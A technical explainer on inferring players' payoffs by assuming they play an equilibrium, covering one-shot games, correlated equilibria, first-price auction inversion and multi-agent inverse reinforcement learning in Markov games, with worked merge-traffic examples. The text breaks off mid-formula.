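# Inferring rewards by assuming people play an equilibrium, and where the assumption fails

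## What is inferred, and what equilibrium assumes

Inverse game theory is the task of finding payoffs that would explain how several people acted when each one's outcome depended on what the others did. Game theory usually derives behaviour from payoffs. In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) instead ask which payoffs could have motivated the players' behaviour in equilibrium. Economists use such inferences to estimate what firms earn from entering a market, and computer scientists use them to learn what people want so that a machine can act on it. When the players interact over many steps, the task is called multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning.

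In a motorway merge, for example, one car comes down the ramp and a driver already in the lane it needs slows down. An observer with a film of the scene wants to infer what each driver wanted. The driver who slowed may be courteous, or may care only about avoiding a collision and have expected the other car to push in. The driver who merged may have been in a hurry, or may have seen a gap opening. *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section* (Kita, 1999) models the scene as a game in which each driver forecasts the other's action, and applies the model to videotaped merges. *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (Kang and Rakha, 2020) presents a later version in which the merging driver can change lane, wait for the other car to pass, or overtake it, while the other driver can yield or block.

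### Why one driver's behaviour is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning was first developed for observing a single person. The observer assumes that the person acts optimally and looks for a reward function that would make the observed actions optimal. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018) explain in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* that the method, when applied to one person among several, treats everyone else as part of the environment. They accept this for a stock market with many traders, whose activities roughly cancel out, but not for a market dominated by a few large traders, because each of those has to consider the others' possible strategies.

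A formula shows what goes wrong. Suppose that player 1's reward in state s depends on both players' actions, r(s, a₁, a₂), and that player 2 chooses a₂ with probability π₂(a₂ | s). A single-person method can at best recover the average

r̄(s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · r(s, a₁, a₂), summed over a₂.

That average depends on both what player 1 wants and what player 2 happened to do. On a road where most drivers yield, pushing in has a high average reward. If the same driver merges in a city where nobody yields, the average falls, although what the driver wants has not changed.

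*Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) tested both methods on a two-player soccer game played on a grid of 20 squares. When the reward depended on actions as well as positions, the single-agent estimates tended to lie far from the true rewards, while the multi-agent estimates overlapped with them considerably. A player that planned from the multi-agent estimates then played against one that planned from the single-agent estimates, and won between 62% and 100% of the games that had a winner, depending on the set-up. The simulated players were built to follow an equilibrium, so the experiment measures the harm from ignoring the opponent but not the harm from assuming an equilibrium where there isn't one.

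When players respond to one another, an observer can't define what is optimal for one player without assuming something about the others. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies this, together with the variety of possible equilibria, as the new difficulty of the multi-agent case. The observer therefore needs a player model, meaning an assumption about how people turn rewards into actions. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) looks for the rewards that make the observed joint actions most probable. That probability is hard to break down into one policy per person without a model of how each person reasons about the others.

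Lin and colleagues say in their 2018 paper that the observer cannot infer the player model from behaviour. They are right when payoffs are unrestricted. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) explains that if every outcome has a payoff of zero, any behaviour is an equilibrium, so no behaviour could count against the assumption that people play one. If the observer restricts the payoffs beforehand, data can sometimes contradict that assumption.

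### Equilibrium in a small game

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the version of the merge below, each player has two actions. The payoffs are invented, and the merging driver's is listed first.

| | Through driver yields | Through driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Merging driver goes | 2, 1 | −5, −5 |
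| Merging driver waits | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest reward, given what the others do. The merging driver's best response is to go if the through driver yields (2 rather than 0) and to wait if the through driver holds speed (1 rather than −5). The through driver's best response is to yield if the merging driver goes and to hold speed if the merging driver waits.

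A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. Here, go and yield is one equilibrium, and wait and hold is another. A third uses mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. The merging driver goes with probability ¼, and the through driver yields with probability ¾. The merging driver then earns ¾ × 2 − ¼ × 5 = ¼ on average by going and ¼ × 1 = ¼ by waiting, so neither action is better. The through driver's two actions also earn the same average payoff as each other.

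In symbols, the strategies σ form a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for every player i and every action aᵢ,

where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff and σ₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's strategies. Inverse game theory reads this inequality backwards, with σ observed and u unknown. From a film of "go and yield", the observer learns that the through driver would rather yield to a car that goes than hold speed against it. The film contains nothing about what that driver would have preferred had the other car waited, and so the courteous driver and the merely careful one still look the same.

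A correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of actions from which no player gains by deviating, given the action recommended to them. For example, a ramp signal produces one if it tosses a coin to choose between "go and yield" and "wait and hold", then tells each driver their part. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players choose independently. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, spreads the interaction over many steps. The players' joint actions earn rewards and change a shared state, and each player cares about the sum of their rewards over time, usually with later ones discounted.

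### Five assumptions in one

*Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information* (Bajari, Hong and Ryan, 2010) assumes that the players' utilities are common knowledge and that a Nash equilibrium generates the outcomes. Applied work needs about five separate claims to get from these assumptions to an estimate, and each can fail while the others hold.

- Rewards are stable and have a form that the observer chose in advance. Bajari and colleagues write each payoff as a function with unknown parameters plus a random term that the players see and the observer does not. Real preferences may fit no such form. Bergerson (2021), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the Allais paradox as an example. Most people take a sure $1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a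 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No fixed values for the three prizes make both choices best.

- Players optimize exactly, given what they believe. Behaviour can still look random from outside. In *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (2025), every firm picks its best action, but shocks to its payoffs that the observer cannot see turn those choices into smooth probabilities. The assumption rules out mistakes, whether chance slips or a steady bias.

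- Beliefs about the others are correct. A driver can optimize perfectly against a false forecast. Suppose the through driver expects the ramp car to push in and slows down, and the ramp car waits. An observer who took "wait and yield" for an equilibrium in pure actions would conclude that this driver likes yielding to a waiting car at least as well as driving on. The true payoffs are 0 and 2. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer, in *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games*, keep rationality and drop equilibrium, and ask how much an observer can still learn about payoffs.

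- Everyone knows the game. Kang and Rakha object to Kita's model on this ground, since it gives drivers perfect information when they have only their eyes to go by. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, drop the assumption for teams: their team members start out ignorant of one another's goals and work them out from behaviour during the task.

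- One equilibrium lies behind all the data. Say that in one town ramp cars always go and through cars yield, and in another ramp cars always wait and through cars hold speed. Pool equal amounts of film from each, and every action occurs half the time. An observer who knows all the payoffs except the cost of a conflict, and who reads those halves as a mixed equilibrium, will put the cost at 1, because that figure leaves both drivers indifferent at one half. The true cost is 5. (A look at the joint outcomes would expose the error, since "go and hold" never occurs.) Bajari and colleagues avoid the assumption by estimating a rule for which equilibrium the players select, alongside the payoffs.

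### How much reasoning equilibrium needs

Critics often describe the assumption in stronger terms. Tian and colleagues write that equilibrium methods treat humans as "perfectly rational optimizers with unbounded intelligence". By intelligence they mean the depth of nested reasoning, such as "I believe that you believe that I believe". They add that equilibrium requires everyone to reason to infinite depth and requires this to be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. "Perfectly rational optimizers" is a fair description, because exact optimization is part of the definition of equilibrium, but "unbounded intelligence" is not.

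*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows what knowledge is sufficient for Nash equilibrium. In its simplest result, if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each choice is then best against the others' actual choices. "Rational" means only that a player maximizes payoff given their beliefs. Players don't need to know each other's payoffs, whether the others are rational, or what the others know. A through driver who sees that the ramp driver has committed to merging, and a ramp driver who sees the gap open, meet the condition without thinking about what the other is thinking.

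Mixed strategies require more assumptions. Aumann and Brandenburger treat them as beliefs, so "goes one time in four" describes the through driver's uncertainty about a merging driver who will in fact either go or not. They call a player's belief about the others' actions a conjecture. With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational and know each other's conjectures. Neither needs to know that the other knows these things. With three or more players, the theorem also requires common knowledge of the conjectures and a common prior, which means that the players' beliefs differ only because their information does. It still does not require common knowledge of the game or of rationality.

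One of their examples shows why a third player matters. Two people play matching pennies, each choosing heads or tails. A third, Matt, chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the pennies match and nothing if they don't. In the only equilibrium, the pennies match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the sure 2. But Matt may believe that each penny is equally likely to show heads or tails and that the two match three times in four. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, and he takes it. Everyone is rational, this is common knowledge, and all agree on how likely each individual player is to make each choice, yet the players' beliefs are not an equilibrium. An observer who assumed equilibrium would have to conclude that Matt values a match at 4 or more.

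These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident. They also don't show that equilibrium is likely. Aumann and Brandenburger call knowledge of what others will do "undoubtedly a strong assumption", and they defend it with a modest example, a car buyer who knows which bargaining statistics the salesman has seen. The conditions are therefore demanding mainly in what they require players to know. Long experience with the same kind of opponent might provide that knowledge. When people face a new game and can only reason about each other's reasoning, the description by Tian and colleagues is much more accurate.

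Many estimators assume even less. *On the iterated estimation of dynamic discrete choice games* (2018) divides Markov perfect equilibrium, the usual concept for firms that compete over time, into three parts: correct beliefs, a strategy that is optimal given those beliefs, and strategies that depend only on the current state. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, point out that once the rivals' strategies are given, each firm faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Two-step methods use this by first estimating from the data how often each firm takes each action in each state, then looking for payoffs that make each firm's choices optimal given its rivals' estimated behavior. Because this doesn't require solving for an equilibrium, economists can estimate games far more complex than those they can usually solve. Kuleshov and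 Schrijvers prove that, in a broad class of one-shot games, it is similarly easy to compute payoffs that fit a given Nash equilibrium, even though it is hard to compute an equilibrium from payoffs.

The shortcut works because it uses the observed frequencies of players' actions as their beliefs about one another. If a firm expected its rivals to act differently, the resulting error ends up in the estimated payoffs.

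### Two lines of work

Economists worked on this problem first. Bajari and colleagues trace applications back to a 1984 study of labour force participation by Bjorn and Vuong. In the early 1990s Bresnahan and Reiss, and separately Berry, inferred profits from which firms had entered which markets. Economists later modelled competition over time, and around 2007 several groups adapted the two-step methods to those models. Computer scientists started around 2010. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, described how to learn a reward for each of four simulated traffic signals, without modelling the signals as players who respond to one another. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell added the equilibrium assumption for one-shot games in 2011, and Reddy and colleagues did the same for games over time a year later. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement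 Learning*, by Yu, Song and Ermon, then introduced a method meant to scale to larger problems.

An economist typically wants payoffs in order to predict something, such as how a subsidy would change the number of firms in a market. Someone building a machine to serve people wants them as the machine's goal. Bergerson describes the usual arrangement, in which a second round of reinforcement learning uses the learned reward to determine how the system behaves. Natarajan and colleagues did this with their traffic signals, using a central controller that maximized a weighted sum of the inferred rewards. An error in the player model then becomes an error in the machine's goal. If the machine mistook the through driver's false forecast for a preference for yielding, it would arrange for that driver to yield more often, and the driver would lose 2 each time the ramp car was going to wait anyway.

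## Recovering payoffs from one-shot games

One-shot games are the easiest setting for inferring payoffs from actions because nothing carries over from one round to the next. The payoffs are the only unknowns if an observer knows which actions each player can choose, has counted how often each combination of actions occurred, and assumes that these frequencies are an equilibrium.

### From "nobody gains" to linear inequalities

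Let p(a) be the share of rounds in which the players chose the combination of actions a, and split a into player i's own action aᵢ and everyone else's actions a₋ᵢ. Observed play is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every pair of actions aᵢ and a′ᵢ,

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0, summed over a₋ᵢ.

In words, if player i had chosen a′ᵢ in every round where i chose aᵢ, i's total payoff would have been no higher. The observer knows p, so each inequality is linear, adding up unknown payoffs multiplied by known numbers. Linear programming, a standard technique for large sets of linear inequalities, can therefore find payoffs that satisfy all of them. Each inequality contains only one player's payoffs, so the observer can solve for each player separately.

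In a Nash equilibrium the players choose independently. The probability of aᵢ then multiplies every term and cancels, which leaves

Σ p(a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

for every action aᵢ that the player sometimes uses. If the player sometimes uses a′ᵢ as well, the same inequality holds with the two actions swapped, and both can be true only if the actions earn the same on average. So a mixed strategy gives the observer an equation, where a pure strategy gives only a bound.

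In the merge example, what an observer can infer depends on which equilibrium the drivers play. Let A be what the merging driver gains by going rather than waiting when the other car yields, and let C be what that driver loses by going when the other car holds its speed. In the payoffs invented earlier, A is 2 and C is 6. If the drivers follow the coin-tossing ramp signal, the merging driver goes only when the other car yields and waits only when it holds its speed, so the inequalities reduce to A ≥ 0 and C ≥ 0. The film is then as consistent with a driver who hates waiting and barely minds a crash as it is with the true driver. If the drivers instead play the mixed equilibrium, the through driver yields three times in four, and the merging driver is indifferent only if ¾A = ¼C, so the observer learns that C is exactly three times A.

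Recovering payoffs from these inequalities is easier than computing a Nash equilibrium because the observer already has the probabilities. When computing an equilibrium, the probabilities are unknowns that multiply one another. Kuleshov and Schrijvers remark that a Nash equilibrium may describe people's behavior poorly because it is hard to compute, and that objection applies even when payoffs are easy to recover.

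### Which games a computer can handle

Larger games are difficult because they have so many unknown payoffs. Seven drivers who each choose among four routes can produce 4⁷ = 16,384 outcomes, and each driver could in principle value every outcome differently. For each driver, the observer has only twelve inequalities to constrain those 16,384 unknowns, one for each ordered pair of routes.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers therefore study games in which a few parameters generate all the payoffs. In a congestion game, for example, a driver's payoff depends on the total delay on the roads they use, and the delay on each road depends only on how many cars are on it. With seven drivers, there are at most seven unknown delays per road. To write down the inequalities, the observer needs the probability that each delay applies, such as the probability that exactly three other drivers take a given road. A computer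 can calculate these probabilities by adding the drivers one at a time and updating the probability of each possible number of cars on the road. This avoids listing every combination of routes, which would take far too long in a large game. The work grows polynomially with the number of players (roughly like its square or cube) rather than exponentially.

The same approach works for most of the compact games that theorists study. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove this for graphical games, where a player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours, and for polymatrix games, where each player plays a separate two-person game against each of the others and receives the sum of the payoffs. They also cover games in which players split the cost of a shared network, and scheduling games in which jobs compete for machines. If the same drivers play on several days with different roads closed, the observer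 adds each day's inequalities, and the set of payoffs that fit can shrink but not grow. The method describes that whole set, so the observer can see how much the data leave undetermined.

All this requires the observer to already know the game's structure. Kuleshov and Schrijvers also consider an observer who has several candidate networks of who affects whom in each game, and has to work out the network along with the payoffs. That problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle in a series of games. Each game stands for a statement of the form "this or this or this is true", and choosing a network for the game means choosing which of the three to call true. Payoffs that explain all the games exist only if these choices never contradict one another. NP-hardness concerns the worst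 case, so a particular junction may be easy, but in general an observer has to assume which drivers were paying attention to which.

### Choosing among the payoffs that fit

Like payoffs of zero, any payoffs that are the same in every outcome fit all behaviour, because every difference in the inequalities is then zero. Multiplying a set of payoffs by a positive number also doesn't change which behaviour it fits. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013), in *Computational Rationalization*, point out that once the observer rules out the trivial payoffs, there may be none left that fit, because real players are imperfect and the observer's description of the game is only approximate. The observer therefore needs rules for choosing payoffs both when too many fit and when none do.

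Kuleshov and Schrijvers require each player's payoff parameters to add up to one. This excludes the all-zero solution, but in graphical games equal payoffs that add up to one still satisfy all the constraints. To avoid equal payoffs, they suggest requiring payoffs of zero or more and picking the set with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. But equal payoffs have the greatest entropy, so this rule selects the solution it was meant to exclude.

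**Maximum entropy.** In the original, shorter paper, also titled *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) instead maximise the entropy of the predicted behaviour. They describe each outcome by features, such as a driver's travel time, distance, fuel use and time spent stopped, and assume that payoff is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights w. For any w, the observer can compute from the data the most that a player would gain on average from a switch such as "whenever you would take the motorway, take the back road". Waugh and colleagues require that, for every w, this largest gain is no bigger in the predicted behaviour than in the observed behaviour. The requirement therefore holds for the true weights, even though the observer doesn't know them. The players need not be in equilibrium, but the prediction must be no further from it than they are.

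Many predictions usually meet this requirement. Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ σ(a) log σ(a), where σ(a) is the predicted probability of outcome a. It is the most random prediction that the requirement allows, and it also has the smallest worst-case error, measured by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens. The solution has the form

σ(a) ∝ exp(−Σ λ_f · r_f(a)), summed over the possible switches f,

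where r_f(a) lists how much the switch f would change each feature in outcome a, and λ_f is a set of weights. An outcome that somebody would badly want to leave gets a low probability.

The payoffs are a by-product of the calculation, which yields a separate set of weights λ_f for every switch. Waugh and colleagues average these weights to get a single estimate of w. They prove results about the predictions, but not about this average. In the abstract of the 2011 paper, they promise to recover a reward function. In the 2013 abstract, they aim instead for good estimates of behaviour, "the only observable quantity".

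The method predicts well from little data. Waugh and colleagues simulated the seven drivers with four routes, gave them a strong preference for short travel times and a slight one for saving fuel, and drew the data from an approximate correlated equilibrium. After sixteen observations, the method's predictions were close to the best it achieved. Counting outcomes did better only after about 10,000 observations. The method needs so little data because it uses only the average gain from each switch and does not have to estimate the probability of every outcome. Waugh and colleagues then changed the game by adding a highway, adding a driver, making fuel matter more or putting roadworks on the main road. In all four cases, the method predicted better than a logistic model that ignored the players' incentives to deviate. With the new highway, the method's error was 3.09 and the logistic model's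 was 4.18, compared with about 6.8 for a uniform guess and 2.7 for the true behaviour. They did not report how close the estimated weights came to the true ones.

Cui, Yu, Pinson and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, choose the payoffs directly. Since any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, the payoff parameters that fit the observations form a cone, and each observation adds flat sides to it. They pick the incenter, the direction that makes the largest angle with the nearest side. A small error in an observation tilts a side of the cone, and a direction in the middle is the least likely to end up outside.

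For the merging driver under the coin-tossing signal, the cone is the quarter-plane where A and C are both positive, and its incenter is the diagonal, A = C. In truth C is three times A. The film doesn't determine this ratio, so the rule would keep giving the same wrong answer however much film of the same kind was added.

Cui and colleagues infer payoffs when actions vary continuously, as with prices, quantities and traffic flows. In equilibrium, a player's payoff cannot have a positive slope in any permitted direction away from the observed action. They tested the method on simulated firms, using 50 random sets of true parameters and 500 equilibria for each set. For two firms competing on price, with parameter vectors scaled to length one, the best version's estimates were an average distance of 0.66 from the true parameters, compared with 0.98 for the best competing method. For three firms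 competing on quantity, the distances were 0.56 and 1.09. These are clear improvements, but a distance of 0.66 corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees, which is a large error when every observation is an exact equilibrium. The best version also relied on extra knowledge about the shape of the firms' profit functions.

**The least total gain.** When no payoffs fit, the observer can look for those that come closest. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, measure closeness by how much the players left on the table. For candidate parameters θ and an observed combination of actions x̂, they compute

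ℓ(θ) = Σ max [Uᵢ(xᵢ, x̂₋ᵢ; θ) − Uᵢ(x̂; θ)],

where Uᵢ is player i's payoff, the maximum is over i's possible actions xᵢ, and the sum is over players. They average this over all the observations and choose the θ that makes it smallest. The measure is zero exactly when x̂ is an equilibrium under θ.

Suppose the ramp car waits in 100 films, and the through driver holds speed in 90 of them and yields in 10. If each film is treated as a separate equilibrium, the films contradict one another unless the through driver is indifferent between the two actions. Now assume the driver prefers one action by a payoff of 1. A driver who prefers to hold speed forgoes a total payoff of 10 by yielding in ten films, while one who prefers to yield forgoes 90 in the others. The rule therefore infers that the driver prefers to hold speed, and treats the ten yields as mistakes.

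The observer has to fix the scale of the preference parameters θ, because doubling θ doubles the measured gain and setting θ to zero removes it. Feik and colleagues suggest requiring the parameters to be nonnegative and sum to one. If payoffs are linear in θ, the measured gain is then convex, so a descent method will not get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. The method also only has to compute each player's best response to the observed actions, without solving for an equilibrium.

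An older method, which Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis published in 2015, uses the slopes of the payoffs at the observed actions. Feik and colleagues compared it with the new method on simulated competition between 20 firms in seven markets, adding random noise to the equilibrium quantities. Without noise, both methods predicted new equilibria almost perfectly. Once the noise passed about 5% of the size of the equilibrium quantities, the older method's errors rose sharply, and additional noisy observations made it worse. The new method deteriorated slowly as noise increased and improved with more data. Feik and colleagues explain that the older method can shrink its apparent errors by flattening the estimated payoffs around the observed actions, which makes players seem nearly indifferent between those actions and similar ones.

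This advantage has limits. Feik and colleagues prove that the two measures are identical when a player's payoff is linear in that player's own action. Expected payoff is always linear in a player's own mixed strategy, so the new measure makes no difference when the observer treats the mixing probabilities as the action, as in the small games below. The noise in the test was also random rather than biased towards one kind of mistake. Feik and colleagues also warn that a model can predict perfectly and still have the wrong parameters.

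### A two-by-two game by hand

An observer who knows enough of the payoffs doesn't need a selection rule. Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, hides one payoff in a game with two players and two actions each, and recovers it from how often the players chose each action. Suppose the row player chooses up or down, the column player chooses left or right, and the row player's payoffs are as follows.

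| Row player's payoff | Column player goes left | Column player goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | x | 0 |
| Down | 9 | 10 |

Let p be the share of rounds in which the column player goes left. On average, up earns the row player px + (1 − p) · 0, and down earns 9p + 10(1 − p). If the row player uses both actions in equilibrium, these must be equal, so

x = 9 + 10(1 − p)/p.

In equilibrium with x = 10, the column player goes left 10 times in 11. Then (1 − p)/p is 1/10, and the formula returns x = 9 + 1 = 10.

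The row player's own choices do not appear in the formula, which requires only that the row player sometimes goes up and sometimes goes down. The observer infers the row player's payoff from how often the column player goes left, because in equilibrium that frequency must keep the row player indifferent between up and down. Suppose that x doubles to 20 and the column player's payoffs stay the same. In equilibrium the row player goes up as often as before, but the column player goes left 10 times in 21 instead of 10 times in 11. An observer who sees the column player go left less often therefore concludes that the row player's payoff for up-left has grown.

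The numbers agree with Game 1 in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008), which reports laboratory experiments on twelve games of this type, each with a single equilibrium in which both players mix. In Game 1 the two players' payoffs add up to the same total in every cell, so the column player wants the row player to earn as little as possible. If the row player goes up with probability q, the row player earns an average of 10q + 9(1 − q) when the column player chooses left and 10(1 − q) when the column player chooses right. The column player is indifferent when these are equal, at q = 1/11. Selten and Chmura give the equilibrium probability of going up as 0.09.

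Even with perfect players, the precision of the estimate depends on which payoff is missing. Over 200 independent rounds at equilibrium, chance alone moves the observed p by about two percentage points in either direction, which moves the estimate of x by about 0.25. If the observer instead knows x but not the 0 in the top right, the same equation gives 10 − p/(1 − p) for that payoff, and the same two points move the estimate by about 2.5. The column player goes right only once in 11 rounds, so the payoffs there have little weight in the row player's comparison, and it takes a large change in the missing payoff to balance a small error in p.

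*Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) extends the approach to players who coordinate. In a game like the merge, every correlated equilibrium is a blend of five basic ones: the two pure equilibria, the mixed one and two that are partly coordinated. These five depend only on one ratio per player, which for the merging driver is A divided by C. The estimator searches for the payoff weights and the blend that together make the observed actions most probable.

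They first tested it on a simulated game in which each player chooses to go or wait, with true payoff weights between 0.3 and 0.7. The data came from a correlated equilibrium, so its model of the players was correct. The average error in the weights was still 0.084 after 2,000 observations, compared with 0.126 for a linear-programming method that Bestick and colleagues published in 2013. One likely reason is that the frequencies of the four outcomes contain only three independent numbers, while the blend alone has four adjustable parts, so different payoffs with different blends can fit the data equally well.

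The estimator did better at a simulated road junction, where payoffs depended on the cars' speeds and distances. Its average error there was 0.017, against 0.111 for the older method. When a simulated signal directed each driver, the estimator correctly predicted 86.4% of decisions, compared with 41.8% for the older method. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues then had the drivers act without a signal. Both equilibrium methods stopped matching the drivers' behaviour, and the comparison continued only with a model in which drivers respond imperfectly to the other driver's last action. That model predicted 72.6% of decisions. All the drivers were simulated, so the results show how the methods perform when their assumptions are deliberately met or broken.

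### Bids in a first-price auction

Economists have used this kind of inversion most directly in studying auctions. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder gets the object and pays that bid. The observer wants to know how much the object was worth to each bidder.

Suppose that there are N bidders. Each draws a value v for the object independently from the same distribution, and knows that value but not the others'. A bidder who wins with a bid of b gets v − b, and a losing bidder gets nothing. Let G(b) be the probability that a single rival bids less than b, and let g(b) be the density of bids at b, which is the slope of G and describes how closely bids crowd together there. A bid of b wins if all N − 1 rivals bid less, so its expected payoff is

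(v − b) · G(b)^(N−1).

Raising the bid slightly makes winning more likely but also more expensive. At the best bid the two effects cancel, so the derivative with respect to b is zero:

(v − b)(N − 1) · G(b)^(N−2) · g(b) − G(b)^(N−1) = 0.

Dividing by G(b)^(N−2) and rearranging gives

v = b + G(b) / ((N − 1) · g(b)).

Everything on the right is observable. The fraction is how much the bidder shaded the bid below the true value. It is small when there are many rivals or when many bids lie close to b, because shading is then risky.

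With two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, each bids half of their value in equilibrium. If a rival does this, a bid of b wins with probability 2b, so the expected payoff (v − b) · 2b is largest at b = v/2. An observer who doesn't know any of this sees only that bids are spread evenly between 0 and ½. So G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2, and the formula gives v = b + 2b/2 = 2b. A bid of 0.30 therefore comes from someone who values the object at 0.60. An observer who wrongly assumed three bidders would add half as much to the bid and put the value at 0.45.

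Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions*, show that the bids and the number of bidders identify the whole distribution of values, without any assumption about its shape. Bajari and Hortacsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, describe a procedure in which the observer estimates G and g from a sample of bids, uses the formula to convert each bid into a value, and then estimates the distribution of those values. In equilibrium higher values lead to higher bids, so the data would contradict the model if the formula assigned a lower value to a higher bid.

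No selection rule is necessary here because the auction's rules determine most of the payoff. Losing is worth zero, and the winner pays in money, which fixes the scale, so the only unknown is one number per bidder. The inversion also doesn't require the observer to solve for the equilibrium bidding rule, but the observer still has to assume that bidders follow this rule. Bajari and Hortacsu note that the rule is the solution to a complicated differential equation, and that even a firm believer in rationality might hesitate to assume that bidders follow it.

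Bajari and Hortacsu also set out two ways of loosening the model. If bidders differ from one another, each faces a different set of rivals, and the formula for bidder i becomes

vᵢ = bᵢ + 1 / Σ [gⱼ(bᵢ)/Gⱼ(bᵢ)], summed over the rivals j,

where Gⱼ and gⱼ describe the bids of rival j alone. The observer then needs many bids from each individual and can no longer pool them. The other change is to allow for risk aversion. The basic formula assumes that bidders maximize their expected money, but a cautious bidder shades less, to avoid losing the object. If a bidder's satisfaction from a profit of m is m^θ, where θ = 1 means no risk aversion, the amount of shading in the formula shrinks in proportion to θ. With θ = ½ and the same evenly spread bids from two bidders, a bid of 0.30 implies a value of 0.45 instead of 0.60.

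## Recovering rewards in games played over time

Most interactions last longer than one move. A driver on a ramp who finds no gap can try again a second later, and what that driver and the one in the next lane do now affects where both cars will be then. An action therefore reflects both the immediate reward and the rewards the player expects later, and the observer has to separate the two.

### States, policies and values

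A Markov game has a set of states, and in each state the players choose their actions at the same time. Their joint action a in state s gives each player i a reward rᵢ(s, a) and moves the game to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). This probability doesn't depend on earlier states or actions. A reward that arrives t steps later counts for γᵗ of its size, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A player's policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

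The value of a state to player i is the discounted total that i can expect from there on, given everyone's policies:

Vᵢ(s) = Σ π(a | s) · [rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vᵢ(s′)],

where π(a | s) is the probability of the joint action, the outer sum runs over joint actions and the inner one over next states. The other players' policies affect both the reward that i gets now and the state that i faces next.

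Suppose that a driver at the end of a ramp earns 10 for merging and −1 for each second without a gap, and can give up at any time for a side road worth 2. The drivers on the motorway open a gap with probability q each second, and γ is 0.9. Waiting for a gap is then worth

V = 10q + (1 − q)(−1 + 0.9V).

The driver waits if q is ½, when V is about 8.2, but with the same preferences takes the side road if q is 1/10, when V is about 0.5. An observer who sees the driver take the side road and knows that q is 1/10 can conclude that merging is worth at most 12.8. An observer who thinks q is ½ will conclude that merging is worth at most 3.2, which rules out the true value of 10.

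In a Nash equilibrium of a Markov game, each player's policy is a best response to the others' policies in every state. To check this, we need only consider deviations where a player changes one action in one state and then returns to the policy.

### Guess, solve, compare, update

The most direct way to infer the rewards is a loop:

1. Guess a reward function for each player.
2. Solve the game for an equilibrium under those rewards.
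3. Compare the behaviour in that equilibrium with the demonstrations, meaning the recorded states and actions.
4. Adjust the rewards to reduce the difference, and return to step 2.

On the ramp with q = ½, an observer might first guess that merging is worth 3. Waiting would then be worth 1.8, so the model predicts that the driver will take the side road. The driver in the film waits, so the observer raises the guess. In a full game, the observer would also have to recompute q after every guess, because the motorway drivers would respond to a ramp driver who behaved differently.

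Step 2 takes nearly all the computation. Equilibria are hard to compute in general, and the loop may need a new one for each of thousands of guesses. A game can also have several equilibria. If the solver returns "wait and hold speed" while the film shows "go and yield", the comparison penalizes rewards that may be correct. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that without listing every equilibrium, it is difficult even to tell whether a correct solution has been found. Most algorithms in use avoid step 2 or make it smaller.

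### When the observer knows the complete policies

An observer who already knows what every player does in every state can skip the solving altogether. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, write the values of all the states as

V = (I − γG)⁻¹ B r,

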